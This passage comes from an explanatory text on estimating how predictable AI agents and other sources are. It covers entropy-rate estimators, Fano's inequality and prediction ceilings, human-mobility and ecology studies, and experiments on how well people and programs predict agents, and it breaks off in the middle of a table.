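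Vegetabile and colleagues did not try three steps of history, because the 7³ = 343 contexts would have outnumbered the roughly 300 transitions in the shortest records. Even two steps, with 7² = 49 contexts, left an average of only about six transitions per context in those records.

### Entropy rates below zero

A recent study of language models shows what can happen when an evaluator extrapolates from estimates like these. Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, had 18 models write essays about countries, capitals, apples, animals and physical constants, for a total of 101.5 million words. He estimated the entropy of the next symbol given histories of increasing length, up to six symbols, and fitted the curve

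f(x) = a·e^(−bx) + c

The constant c, where the curve levels off at an infinitely long history, was his estimate of the entropy rate. He reported the models in two groups, named after the services that supplied them:

| Temperature | Mistral: rate | Mistral: million words | Blablador: rate | Blablador: million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.450 | 15.3 | 0.530 | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.433 | 15.2 | 0.549 | 9.6 |
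| 0.7 | 0.463 | 16.4 | 0.587 | 10.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 | 0.571 | 7.0 |
| 1.5 | Below 0 | 10.6 | Below 0 | 0.14 |

The method failed at temperature 1.5, where it gave a negative entropy rate, which is impossible for a source that emits separate symbols. Scharringhausen suggests that the Blablador sample was too small. A small sample doesn't explain the Mistral result, which came from more text than the Mistral estimate at temperature 1.0.

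Context counting offers a better explanation. High-temperature text is more varied, so a sample of the same size covers a smaller share of the possible sequences. The estimates for long histories then fall too far, as they did for the agent that chose its tools at random. That agent's last two estimates were 1.9 and 0.2 bits, and a straight line through them falls below zero at the next step. Any method that extrapolates such a fall to infinitely long histories can produce a negative value, which is impossible.

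The other results need the same caution. Raising the temperature flattens a model's next-token probabilities, so a method that finds almost no effect between 0.3 and 1.0 is probably missing a real difference. Greater bias in the estimate may have offset the extra randomness. Or histories of a few characters may mostly capture spelling, which temperature hardly affects.

Even the unit is unclear. Scharringhausen reports results in bits per word, but when he discusses sample size he assumes an alphabet of about 45 letters, digits and special characters, which gives 45⁴, or about four million, four-character sequences. Characters fit the numbers better, since his figure for written American English, 0.716, is plausible per character but very low per word. However, if the unit is words, six-word histories would leave almost every context with a single example, which could also produce very low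 values. Readers can't check the code to settle the question, because the paper's reference for it leads to notes on a LaTeX citation package.

Scharringhausen concludes that text from language models has a lower entropy rate than human text. This may be true, but the estimates are weak evidence for it, partly because the models' essays covered a narrow set of topics while the human text came from many genres.

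### Limiting the rate from above

A trained predictor's long-run average surprisal on new data is an upper bound on the entropy rate. A poor predictor gives a looser but still valid bound.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used four language models in this way, measuring each model's average surprise at the next part of a real text as the preceding context grew. On web pages, the average surprise was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of leveling off, whereas Shannon had thought it stopped falling after about 100. Three of the models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, although they differed noticeably at short range. Poetry was harder to predict, and the average surprise seemed to level off.

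Without using any model, Scheibner and colleagues found a small amount of mutual information between characters thousands of positions apart, so the long-range structure isn't an artifact of the models. A curve fitted to histories of six characters could not reveal this dependence. An agent that works from a long document or a long log of its own actions may likewise depend on details much further back than the histories an evaluator can feasibly count.

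For the limit to be valid, the evaluator must use the predictor's surprise at what actually happened, because the uncertainty in its predictions can be too low. One of the four models, Qwen3 8B, was consistently overconfident. The test data must also be new to the predictor, since memorizing a text lowers a model's surprise at it. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether the differences between genres come from the texts themselves or the models' training data.

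An evaluator can compare this upper limit with the plug-in estimate to judge whether she has enough data. Suppose she estimates the two-state robot's policy from 100 steps. On average, the estimated policy has a surprise of about 0.54 bits per step on those 100 steps and about 0.57 on new ones, while the true rate is 0.56. If the gap between the two figures is wide, she needs more data. Once it is narrow, she has enough for the length of history she chose, but a longer history might still lower both figures.

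### Behavior that changes over time

All these estimators assume that the agent's statistics stay the same while the evaluator collects data. Vegetabile and colleagues warn that animals easily break this assumption, because an individual may be predictable in a familiar place and erratic in a new one. They recommend observation periods long enough to estimate the rate but short enough for behavior to remain stable.

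A model update can break the assumption that all runs come from the same distribution. Suppose a delivery agent always takes the left corridor before an update and always takes the right one after it. Pooling ten runs from before the update with ten from after gives an entropy of one bit, although each version is perfectly predictable. That bit is uncertainty about which version produced the run. It belongs in the score for a customer who doesn't know about updates, but an evaluator comparing the two versions should record the version and date of every run and keep the samples separate.

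Changes can also happen within a run, like the rise in entropy that Cao and colleagues found as models' texts grew longer. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes TraceToChain, a program that fits Markov chains to agents' logs and tests whether the fit is adequate. One test checks whether two steps of history predict the next step better than one, after a penalty for the extra parameters. The other compares the lengths of successful runs with those the fitted chain predicts. If either test fails, the paper recommends dividing the logs into segments before pooling counts.

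Both tests are necessary. On 15 sets of simulated logs with two steps of memory, the timing test accepted the one-step model every time, and the test of memory rejected it every time. These experiments used simulated logs, so it is still unclear how often real agents would pass. Dividing the logs makes the estimates more biased, because each segment contains less data.

### Testing the estimator before trusting it

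An evaluator should first try the estimator on a simulated agent whose entropy she can calculate. The simulation should have the same number of tools, runs and steps as the real data, and about as much memory as the real agent seems to have. These details can change which estimator is best. De Gregorio and colleagues compared ten estimators on sequences with one step of memory. The Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek estimator, a Bayesian method that starts with roughly equal belief in every possible value of the entropy, had the best overall balance of bias and variance. They cite an earlier comparison on independent, uniformly distributed data in which a different estimator did best.

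The next step is to plot the estimate against the number of runs, using random subsets of the data. For the agent with 20 trajectories, the plug-in estimate is 2.91 bits at ten runs, 3.52 at 20 and 3.93 at 40. The estimate is still climbing steeply, so 40 runs are too few. The curve can also be flat when there are too few runs. Suppose an agent follows one script 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of a million others at random. Its entropy is 0.28 bits, but about 90% of ten-run samples contain only the usual script, which gives a flat curve at zero.

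The evaluator should then report an interval. For a single long record, she can use the *stationary bootstrap*, which builds artificial records by joining randomly chosen blocks of the real one and measures how much the estimate varies across these records. Sampling blocks instead of single steps preserves the order of nearby steps. Vegetabile and colleagues suggest an average block length of log₂ n divided by the estimated rate, or about 18 steps for a 1,000-step record of the two-state robot. In their simulations, the standard errors were usually a little too large, which is safer than too small. If she has many short runs, she can resample whole runs instead.

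*Truly Bayesian Entropy Estimation* (Papageorgiou and Kontoyiannis, 2022) calculates a probability distribution over possible values of the entropy rate. On 1,000 steps from a process with a true rate of 1.02 nats, the method gave 1.005 with a standard deviation of 0.017. The distribution can also show uncertainty that a single estimate with a margin of error would hide. In another test, it had two separate peaks because the data did not show whether the process had three steps of memory or none.

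For the two-state robot, a typical estimate from 1,000 steps would be 0.56 bits per step, with a 95% interval of about ±0.07 bits. The plug-in bias at that length is only about 0.001 bits, so the interval is trustworthy if one step of history is enough. An interval from ten runs of the 20-trajectory agent would be misleading, and only the test on a simulated agent would reveal the error. Resampling ten runs can never produce a plug-in estimate above 3.32 bits, so the interval cannot include the true value of 4.32 bits.

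## Converting entropy into a ceiling on prediction accuracy

A manager deciding whether people can work beside the two-state robot would find it more useful to know how often a good guess about its next step will be right than to know its entropy, 0.56 bits per step. *Fano's inequality* converts an entropy into a *prediction ceiling*, the highest rate of correct predictions that the entropy allows.

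### How Fano's inequality works

Suppose an observer guesses the agent's next action from N options and is wrong with probability e. Anyone who knows her guess can describe the true action in two parts. The first part is whether the guess was right, which carries at most H_b(e) bits on average. The second part, needed only when the guess was wrong, is which of the other N − 1 actions occurred, and it carries at most log₂(N − 1) bits. Together the two parts identify the action, so the entropy cannot exceed their total:

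H ≤ H_b(e) + e log₂(N − 1), where H_b(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

*Quantum information theory* presents the same argument in a formal proof. According to *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012), Fano proposed the inequality in 1952 and formally published it in 1961.

To find the ceiling, an evaluator replaces the ≤ with an equals sign, solves for e numerically, and subtracts e from 1. The two-state robot has only two actions, so the last term is zero, and H_b(e) equals 0.56 bits when e is 0.13. Its ceiling is therefore about 87%.

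The best possible predictor doesn't reach that. After the robot drives, the best guess is that it will drive again, which is right 90% of the time. After it waits, either guess is right half the time. The overall accuracy is

5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 83.3%

The gap comes from averaging the entropy before converting it. With two actions, Fano's inequality gives the exact maximum accuracy for each state, which is 90% for 0.47 bits and 50% for one bit. But the relation between entropy and accuracy is curved, so converting the average entropy gives a higher figure than averaging the two accuracies. An evaluator who has a separate entropy for each state should convert each one before averaging.

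An observer who ignores the robot's last step and always guesses "drive" is also right 83.3% of the time. Seeing the last step lowers the entropy from 0.65 to 0.56 bits without making the best guess more accurate. That information still helps someone who needs to know the probability, such as a worker who will cross the robot's path only if the chance that it drives is below 60%.

### Equal entropies, different accuracies

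If an agent has ten actions and an entropy of 1 bit per step, the ceiling on prediction accuracy is about 86.5%. Accuracy can reach this ceiling if the agent takes one action 86.5% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. But if each step is a fair choice between two known actions, the entropy is also 1 bit, and no predictor can be right more than 50% of the time.

A matching lower bound says how bad the best predictor's accuracy can be. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) credits several researchers with showing that the best predictor's error is at most half the entropy in bits:

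e ≤ H / 2

To prove that the entropy is at least 2e, let p be the probability of the most likely action, so that e = 1 − p. If p is at least one half, the entropy is at least the binary entropy H_b(e), which is at least 2e in this range. If p is below one half, every action has a surprise of at least log₂(1/p), which is more than 2e. Entropy is the average surprise, so it is also more than 2e. The bound is linear in e, so it also holds when entropy and e are averaged over different situations.

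| Agent | Entropy (bits) | Guaranteed accuracy | Best possible accuracy | Fano ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state robot | 0.56 | 72.1% | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Impatient robot, which never waits twice in a row | 0.67 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 82.6% |
| Ten actions, one usual and nine equally rare | 1 | 50% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Ten actions, always a fair choice between two | 1 | 50% | 50% | 86.5% |

An agent can even have higher entropy than another and still be easier to predict. An agent that takes its usual action 80% of the time and splits the other 20% evenly among nine other actions has an entropy of 1.36 bits. This is higher than the entropy of the agent in the last row, but an observer can correctly guess the first agent's next action far more often.

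The range between the guaranteed accuracy and the ceiling widens as the number of options grows. When the entropy H is above one bit, the best accuracy is at least 2^(−H), which is a stronger guarantee than 1 − H/2. A study of 927 Twitter users, described in the 2025 review by Xu and colleagues, estimated the entropy of a user's next word at 6.6 bits, given that user's earlier posts. Fano's inequality then gave a ceiling of 53.8%, but the guaranteed accuracy is only about 1%. A ceiling calculated for a language model's tokens has the same weakness, because there are tens of thousands of options.

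### The 93% ceiling for human movement

Researchers have tested this method most thoroughly on people's movements. *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) used three months of phone company records, which showed the nearest tower whenever a person used a phone, to estimate how well anyone could predict which tower a person would be near in the next hour. A typical person's location was unknown in about 70% of hours, so the paper estimated what the entropy would have been with complete records. It excluded the 5,000 people with the most gaps, leaving 45,000.

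A typical person visited about 64 places, which would give 6 bits of entropy if they chose each hour's location independently and with equal probability. The estimated entropy was about 0.8 bits, and the ceilings on prediction accuracy clustered tightly around 93%. People who regularly traveled hundreds of kilometers had about the same ceiling as people who stayed within ten kilometers.

By itself, an entropy of 0.8 bits guarantees only that the best achievable accuracy is at least 60%. Song and colleagues also tested a simple rule, guessing the place where the person was most often found at that hour of the week, and it was right about 70% of the time. That figure may be slightly too high, because they appear to have chosen and scored the guesses on the same records, with around four known locations for each hour of a typical person's week. Their evidence therefore put the best achievable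 accuracy between roughly 70% and 93%.

Song and colleagues called the ceiling "the fundamental limit" for each person, but it applies only to observers who know only the person's past locations. A friend who has seen the person's calendar could do better. In the Twitter study, adding the posts of a user's contacts raised the estimated ceiling from 53.8% to 64%. An observer may also lack the computing power to reach the ceiling. The agent that uses a secret key to choose among four corridors has a Shannon entropy rate of zero and so a ceiling of 100%, but no feasible observer without the key can expect to be right much more than 25% of the time.

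### People mostly stay where they are

Much of the 93% came from people not moving. In *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016) analyzed location data from 604 participants in a Copenhagen study, most of them students. Using hourly steps and areas about as large as those around the phone towers, they found a ceiling of 95.5%. A predictor that always guessed the person would be in the same place at the next step was right 88.3% of the time.

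They argued that the ceiling approaches 100% as the time steps get shorter or the areas get larger, whatever the person does. For example, if the two-state robot's log records each step ten times, nine out of ten entries repeat the one before, and the best accuracy rises from 83.3% to 98.3%.

Ikanovic and Mollgaard then predicted which place a person would go to next, instead of where they would be in the next hour. They removed travel, grouped the remaining points into places and recorded each stay as a single entry, however long it lasted. The ceiling fell to 71.1%. A predictor that guessed whichever place most often followed the current one was right 39.8% of the time.

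Removing repeats can also raise the ceiling. If the same method is used to record each of the robot's stretches of driving or waiting as a single entry, the entries alternate and the next one is always predictable. All the uncertainty was about how long each stretch would last. Likewise, for a coding agent that edits a file 20 times and then runs a test, predicting which tool comes next is separate from predicting when the agent will change tools. An evaluator who reports a high accuracy for the next tool call should also report the accuracy of always guessing the previous tool.

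### Predictors that beat the ceiling

No predictor can beat a correct ceiling in the long run unless it has information that the entropy calculation left out. Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility*, nevertheless found predictors that beat the estimated ceiling on three sets of location data. They calculated the ceilings with a Lempel–Ziv entropy estimate, as Song and colleagues had done, and compared them with the accuracy of several models at predicting the next place:

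| Data | Estimated ceiling | Markov chain with two steps of memory | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivaMov (Lyon) | 50% | 47% | 76% |
| Nokia (Lake Geneva) | 65% | 70% | 78% |
| GeoLife (Beijing) | 43% | 40% | 70% |

Fano's inequality can also convert an accuracy into an upper bound on entropy, which shows how far off the entropy estimates were. Being right 70% of the time among GeoLife's 3,892 places is possible only if the entropy, given the network's inputs, is at most 4.5 bits. The estimate was 7.8 bits.

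Kulkarni and colleagues argue that neural networks beat the ceiling because they can use connections between distant parts of a person's record, which the Lempel–Ziv method misses. That is probably part of the explanation, but a Markov chain with only two steps of memory also beat the ceiling on the Nokia data. They also write that Fano's inequality assumes a Markov process. The proof above doesn't need that assumption, so the error is in the entropy estimate.

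*Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (Han, Sun and Zheng, 2018) reports a similar failure for car trips through a road network. A neural network predicted the next stretch of road with 87.8% accuracy, above the compression-based ceiling of about 82%. The paper attributes the low ceiling to the slow convergence of Lempel–Ziv estimates, especially with many options and short records. The data contained over 70 million trips, but an average trip covered only 35 stretches of road. Agents' logs are often similar, with many short runs and many possible actions.

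Han and colleagues also proposed two remedies. One is to join many trips into a long sequence. The other is to label each road by its rank among the exits from a junction, which replaces tens of thousands of road names with a handful of labels. An evaluator could similarly label an agent's action as "the most common next step here" or "the second most common", as long as the log still records which action each label stood for.

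A higher entropy gives a lower ceiling, so a safe ceiling requires an entropy estimate that is certainly not too high. The usual estimates, compressed lengths and the average surprise of trained predictors, are upper limits on the entropy, so the ceilings calculated from them may be too low. These upper limits do, however, guarantee a minimum for the best possible accuracy. If a predictor averages 0.6 bits of surprise on new steps of the two-state robot, the true entropy is at most 0.6 bits and the best possible accuracy is at least 70%.

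A mistake with units can instead make the ceiling too high. In *On Predictability of Time Series*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2018; a different Xu from the 2025 review) noticed that some researchers had calculated entropy with natural logarithms, which give nats, and then used it in a formula that requires bits. A nat is larger than a bit, so the entropy value is too small and the ceiling too high. For the two-state robot, the mistake raises the ceiling from 87% to 92.4%. It raised the average ceiling from 39% to 63% in records of whom 22 participants at a Bucharest university met. The 2025 review still prints the entropy formula with a natural logarithm and Fano's formula with base 2.

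Xu, Yin and colleagues discovered the mismatched units by testing the method on artificial sequences whose maximum prediction accuracy was known. In one type of sequence, the next item follows a fixed cycle with probability p and is otherwise chosen at random from m items, so the maximum accuracy is p + (1 − p)/m. Once the units matched, the method estimated this maximum well for regular sequences but still overestimated it for nearly random ones.

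### Tighter ceilings and direct estimates

The 2025 review describes two ways of improving the conversion. One is to count only the options possible at each moment. Song and colleagues set N to the number of places a person had ever visited, although nobody can reach all of them within an hour. Later researchers instead set N to the largest number of different places that followed any single place in the record. This lowered the ceiling at every resolution they tried, in some cases by more than 30%.

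The same correction matters for agents, because many tools make sense only after others. For the ten-action agent with 1 bit of entropy, the ceiling falls from 86.5% to 77.3% if at most three actions are possible at any step, and to the correct 50% if only two are. However, a short log may omit some possible next actions, which can make the ceiling too low.

The other improvement, developed for recommender systems, relaxes Fano's assumption that all actions except the most likely one are equally probable. It also uses how probable the second choice is compared with the first, and so on for up to about ten choices. If an evaluator knows that the ten-action agent's top two actions are always equally likely, this method also gives a ceiling of 50%. When the ratios come from a curve fitted to many users, as they did in the recommender research, the result is an estimate and not a guaranteed ceiling.

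Xu and colleagues also describe a way to avoid entropy altogether. The *Bayes error rate* is the lowest error that any classifier can achieve from its inputs. If the inputs are the agent's past and the classes are its possible next actions, then

best accuracy = 1 − Bayes error rate

This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it lets evaluators use statistical methods for classification. The review reports tests on three kinds of artificial sequence, in which the true accuracy fell within the classification-based limits, while entropy-based estimates were sometimes far from it. These results are encouraging, though artificial sequences are simpler than most agents' logs.

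When the agent has few possible actions and the observer has a short memory, an evaluator can estimate the best possible accuracy by guessing the most common next action in each situation and counting how often the guess is right. If she chooses and scores the guesses on the same data, the estimate is too high on average. For example, ten trips of the coin agent would give an average of 62%, when the true figure is 50%. If she scores the guesses on new runs instead, the expected result is at most the best possible accuracy for an observer with that memory.

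### Permutation entropy and ecological forecasts

Fano's inequality needs a finite list of options, so it doesn't apply directly to quantities such as speed or population size. Ecologists often use *permutation entropy*, which ignores the sizes of the values and looks only at their order. Pennekamp and colleagues illustrate it with the sequence 6, 9, 11, 6, 8, 13, 5, 3. It contains six overlapping windows of three values, and three different values can come in six possible orders:

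| Order within the window | Examples | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Rises twice | 6, 9, 11 and 6, 8, 13 | 2 |
| Rises, then falls below the start | 9, 11, 6 and 8, 13, 5 | 2 |
| Falls, then rises partway back | 11, 6, 8 | 1 |
| Falls twice | 13, 5, 3 | 1 |
| Rises, then falls partway back | None | 0 |
| Falls, then rises above the start | None | 0 |

The entropy of these frequencies is 1.92 bits. Dividing by the maximum, log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, gives a permutation entropy of 0.74. The scale runs from 0, when every window has the same order, to 1, when all orders are equally common.

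Pennekamp and colleagues calculated a version that gives more weight to windows with larger changes, so that small measurement errors matter less. They applied it to 461 records of animal and other populations, with 30 to 197 observations each. For each record, they fitted forecasting models to the first two thirds and measured the models' forecast error on the rest.

As expected, records with higher permutation entropy were harder to forecast. Permutation entropy explained 21% of the variation in forecast error, more than any other factor in the study. Record length came next, with 18%, and all the factors together explained 35%. Some of the remaining variation may reflect the forecasts themselves, because they all came from one family of models. In one case the model produced an extreme outlier, and in another it missed a continuing decline.

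In simulations, strong random disturbances to the population at every step largely hid the relationship between permutation entropy and forecast error. Permutation entropy could also be high for a regular cycle. If a population alternates between a high and a low value, and the analyst compares only every second observation, the values in each window are nearly equal. Tiny errors then determine their order, and the permutation entropy is close to 1.

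Xu and colleagues warn that one minus the permutation entropy, unlike Fano's ceiling, isn't a strict limit, and that its absolute value has no clear meaning, so it can't be read as a rate of correct predictions. For example, the endlessly repeating sequence 1, 3, 2, 1, 3, 2 is perfectly predictable, but its windows show three different orders equally often, so its permutation entropy is 0.61 and one minus that is 0.39. The calculation uses how often each pattern occurs but not which pattern follows which, just as action entropy leaves out the order of an agent's actions.

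Permutation entropy could still help an evaluator compare numerical records from similar agents, such as the speeds of two robots. Pennekamp and colleagues note that it rarely works with fewer than 30 observations and that researchers have no agreed way to calculate its margin of error. They also excluded records in which more than 15% of the values were equal, which would rule out the record of a robot that spends much of its time standing still. The measure doesn't suit a list of tool calls, because "search" is neither greater nor less than "send email". If an evaluator numbered the tools alphabetically, renaming a tool could change the agent's score.

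## Comparing the scores with what people and models predict

A prediction ceiling describes the best possible observer, and real observers may predict much less accurately. An evaluator can measure the gap with a *forecast test*. Before each of the agent's steps, an observer assigns a probability to every action in the alphabet. The evaluator records the surprise of the action the agent takes and averages it over many steps. This average equals the agent's entropy rate plus a penalty for wrong probabilities, so subtracting the entropy rate leaves the observer's error.

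Suppose an observer thinks the two-state robot's next step doesn't depend on its last one, so she always gives driving a probability of 5/6. She averages 0.65 bits of surprise per step, but would average 0.56 if she used the robot's true probabilities, so her error is 0.09 bits. About three quarters of that error comes from the one step in six that follows a wait, when she still gives driving a probability of 5/6 but the robot is equally likely to drive or wait.

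| Observer of the two-state robot | Correct guesses | Average surprise (bits) | Observer's own error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the policy | 83.3% | 0.56 | 0 |
| Ignores the last step | 83.3% | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Gives driving 0.99 at every step | 83.3% | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| Gives even odds and guesses at random | 50% | 1 | 0.44 |

Counting correct guesses can't distinguish the first three observers, because each gets the most guesses right by always guessing "drive". The forecast test can, because it also scores their confidence. Observers have no reason to exaggerate their confidence, since they expect the least surprise when they report the probabilities they believe. If an observer gives an action zero probability and the agent takes it, the average surprise becomes infinite, so the evaluator should set a minimum probability, such as 1% per action.

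The evaluator must calculate the entropy rate using the same alphabet and information as the forecasts. If she has only an upper bound on the rate, such as a trained predictor's average surprisal, subtracting it will make the observer's error look too small. For the agent with the secret key, she should subtract the time-bounded entropy instead of the entropy rate. Otherwise, she will count 2 bits per step as people's error when no feasible observer could avoid them.

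The test also needs many forecasts. Measuring the 0.09-bit error with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 4,400 steps if the evaluator subtracts the known rate from the average surprise. If she knows the policy, she can instead calculate the penalty at each step from the probabilities that the policy and the observer assign, and she then needs only about 130 steps.

### Guessing among 36 squares or four quadrants

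Researchers often ask people for a single guess and score it as right or wrong. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, tested how much this scoring leaves out. In their study, 86 people who did not study computer science watched an agent play three games of a larger version of tic-tac-toe, with 36 squares and four in a row to win, and then predicted four of its moves. The agent rated each square by its chance of winning minus its chance of losing.

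| Move | Correct predictions out of 86 | Most popular guess |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | – |
| Second | 3 | A different square, which 53 people chose |
| Third | 3 | A different square, which 38 people chose |
| Fourth | About 80 | The agent's move, which won the game |

On the second and third moves, people did hardly better than guessing at random among the 36 squares. On the fourth, nearly everyone was right. The average over all four is 28%, but it would have been much higher if the experimenters had picked more winning moves, so we can't infer much about the agent as a whole from accuracy on a few chosen moves.

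Koujalgi and colleagues propose giving partial credit based on the agent's own ratings. On the first move, the agent rated its choice at 0.212 and the next best square at 0.201. On the second, the ratings were 0.244 and 0.201. Someone who guessed the second-best square each time would be one rank off both times but would lose about four times as much value on the second move.

Partial credit measures how highly the agent rated a guess, not how much the observer knew. Suppose an observer gives one square a probability of 0.4 and another 0.35, and the agent takes the second. Her top guess is wrong, but her surprise is only 1.5 bits, compared with 5.2 bits for someone who gives all 36 squares equal odds. Scoring her probabilities gives her credit for this without using the agent's ratings. Filling in 36 probabilities is tedious, but an evaluator could ask for the three most likely moves and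 their probabilities, then spread the remaining probability evenly over the other squares.

The experiment also compared eight groups who saw different charts of the agent's ratings, or none. There were no significant differences between the groups when guesses were scored as right or wrong. With partial credit, there was one significant difference, on the first move. A group with two kinds of chart guessed squares that ranked 15.4 places below the agent's choice on average, compared with 10.6 for people with no charts. The p-value was 0.042, and the experiment tested several moves and measures, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

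The problem persisted with a smaller alphabet. Koujalgi and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which 124 people predicted 14 decisions by an agent controlling a tank. The agent attacked whichever of four quadrants it estimated would earn the most points. People rarely predicted some of the quadrants, and scoring with partial credit again showed no significant differences between those who saw explanations and those who didn't. Someone who knew the agent's estimates could have predicted every attack, so all the mistakes came from the observers.

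### Plans that people can complete

An agent can also choose actions that help observers predict what it will do next. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018) programmed a robot that had to visit several targets in any order. Five targets can be visited in 120 orders, so an observer who considers every order equally likely has 6.9 bits of uncertainty. The *t-predictability* of a plan is the probability that an observer who knows the task correctly infers all the remaining actions after seeing the first t.

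To calculate it, Fisac and colleagues assumed that people expect short routes but allow for some inefficiency:

P(route) ∝ e^(−β × length)

The higher β is, the more efficient the observer expects the robot to be. Suppose β = 1 and the robot has two ways left to finish, with lengths 10 and 11. The observer gives the shorter one a probability of 0.73, and if the robot takes it, her surprise is 0.45 bits. If the lengths are 10 and 14, the probability is 0.98 and the surprise is 0.03 bits. The robot can therefore reduce her surprise by starting in a way that leaves one finish clearly shorter than the others, even if this makes the whole route longer.

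In an online experiment, 200 people each watched robots visit zero, one or two targets and then predicted the order of the rest. One robot took the shortest route. The other two chose routes whose remaining order would be easiest to predict after one target or after two. People predicted best when the robot had planned for the number of targets they saw, although after two targets their accuracy did not differ significantly between the robots that had planned for one and for two. Across layouts and conditions, predicted accuracy correlated with actual accuracy at 0.87.

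Each robot calculated a single best route for each layout, so all three had an entropy of zero for someone who knew their planning methods. The differences in accuracy therefore came entirely from what people expected. The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary tasks, because Fisac and colleagues selected layouts where planning for the observer should help most.

Planning for a predictable ending can make a robot's first steps seem strange. People who saw two targets did not prefer the robot that had planned for two, and some complained about its "weird starting points." One person who saw fewer targets felt that this robot was trying to trip her up.

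A second experiment tested whether better predictions help people work with a robot. Fourteen people steered a small robot to jam sensors at a larger robot's third, fourth and fifth stops before it arrived. They succeeded more often when the larger robot had planned a route that would be predictable after its first stop, and 12 of the 14 preferred this robot to the one that took the shortest route.

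*How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* (2024) extends this approach, called *observer-aware planning*, to an observer who predicts the agent's next action or state at every step. The agent's reward depends on what this observer would believe about its policy. The paper assumes that the observer knows the agent's task and expects the agent to carry it out with a partly random policy. It tests the method in two kinds of grid world.

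Observer-aware planning aims to make a robot's behavior less surprising to an observer, while the entropy penalty of Jarne Ornia and colleagues aims to make the behavior itself less random. A robot that always passes a pillar on the left has zero entropy, but a newcomer who sees two equally short routes, and expects either one equally, has one bit of surprise the first time. A robot that plans for the newcomer would approach from a side where the left route is clearly shorter. The benefit depends on how closely the robot's model of the observer matches the real observer.

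### Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

People's predictions can improve even when the agent doesn't change. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Guo and colleagues showed 29 people recordings of a simulated rescue, where a medic heals victims and an engineer clears rubble. The participants predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation of its behavior and then predicted again.

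To write the explanations, Zhang and colleagues trained a decision tree to imitate the agent. They extracted the rules that led the tree to the current action and had a language model put them into plain English. They compared these explanations with three others: one that a language model wrote from examples of the agent's behavior, one that put the same rules into a fixed template, and one by a human expert.

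| Comparison | How many times higher the odds of a correct prediction were with the new explanations |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 |
| Language model given examples of behavior | 14.2 |
| Rules in template wording | 18.1 |
| Human expert | No significant difference |

For example, if people were right 40% of the time without help, quadrupling their odds would make them right 73% of the time. Together, the odds ratios suggest that the example-based and template explanations were worse than no explanation. They also make it unlikely that people improved simply by considering the question twice, because everyone did that.

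People couldn't tell which explanations were helping. They showed no significant preference for the new explanations over the example-based ones, and they couldn't reliably identify false details. The participants were a small group of university students, so the exact odds ratios are uncertain.

An assumption about the agent's goal explains some of the misleading text. In 20 cases, the agent was searching rooms before helping anyone, but its action was also consistent with a strategy of rescuing victims immediately. GPT-4 recognized the search strategy in none of these cases when it had only examples of behavior, and in 18 when it had the rules.

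### People and programs predicting scripted agents

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions of agents that followed fixed scripts. The researchers wrote ten scripts, such as patrolling clockwise or carrying a green block to a corner, for a grid with walls and colored blocks. An observer who knew the list would need at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to identify the script, and could then predict every later step.

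The participants, who didn't have the list, watched three runs by an agent and the first 20 steps of another, then predicted its next five actions. In a separate experiment, 25 people made the same kind of prediction about human players acting out the scripts.

Jha and colleagues built a program called ROTE and compared its predictions with people's. ROTE uses a language model to write 30 short programs that might explain the observed steps, gives more weight to those that fit, and combines their predictions. When predicting scripted agents about ten steps ahead, ROTE was right 52% of the time. Prompting a language model directly for the next action gave at most 34% accuracy, and random guessing among the six actions would give 17%.

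ROTE was not significantly less accurate than people, which suggests that people also made many mistakes about deterministic agents. The comparison is rough because people saw three extra runs and predicted only five steps.

ROTE's accuracy fell to 33% when it predicted human players. It predicted some repetitive movements better than people did, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down. People were much better at predicting a clockwise patrol and behavior in tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Jha and colleagues caution that the distinction between routines and goals doesn't explain all the variation between tasks.

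Repetition alone didn't make the scripted agents much easier for ROTE to predict. ROTE's accuracy correlated only weakly with how often an agent returned to the same state (0.30) and hardly at all with how often it repeated an action (0.06). A measure based only on action frequencies would therefore have predicted ROTE's accuracy poorly.

ROTE also predicted the actions of agents built on language models as they did chores in a simulated home. It named the next tool correctly 54% of the time, compared with at most 33% for a language model asked directly. The predictions covered 19 high-level actions but not which object the agent would use, so this shows only that ROTE could predict the general steps of a chore.

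### Expecting a language model to succeed

People who use language models usually care more about whether the model's answer will be right than about what the model will do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks. Each person estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered another question, and then revised the estimate.

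For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimates. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise them. It predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

They then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight language models. If b is the probability a person gives to a correct answer, the score counts b when the model is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong. A higher α represents higher stakes. With α = 1, right and wrong answers count equally. With α = 99, the score suits a person who uses a model only when at least 99% sure it will be right.

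| Language model | Score for a 50% threshold | Score for a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
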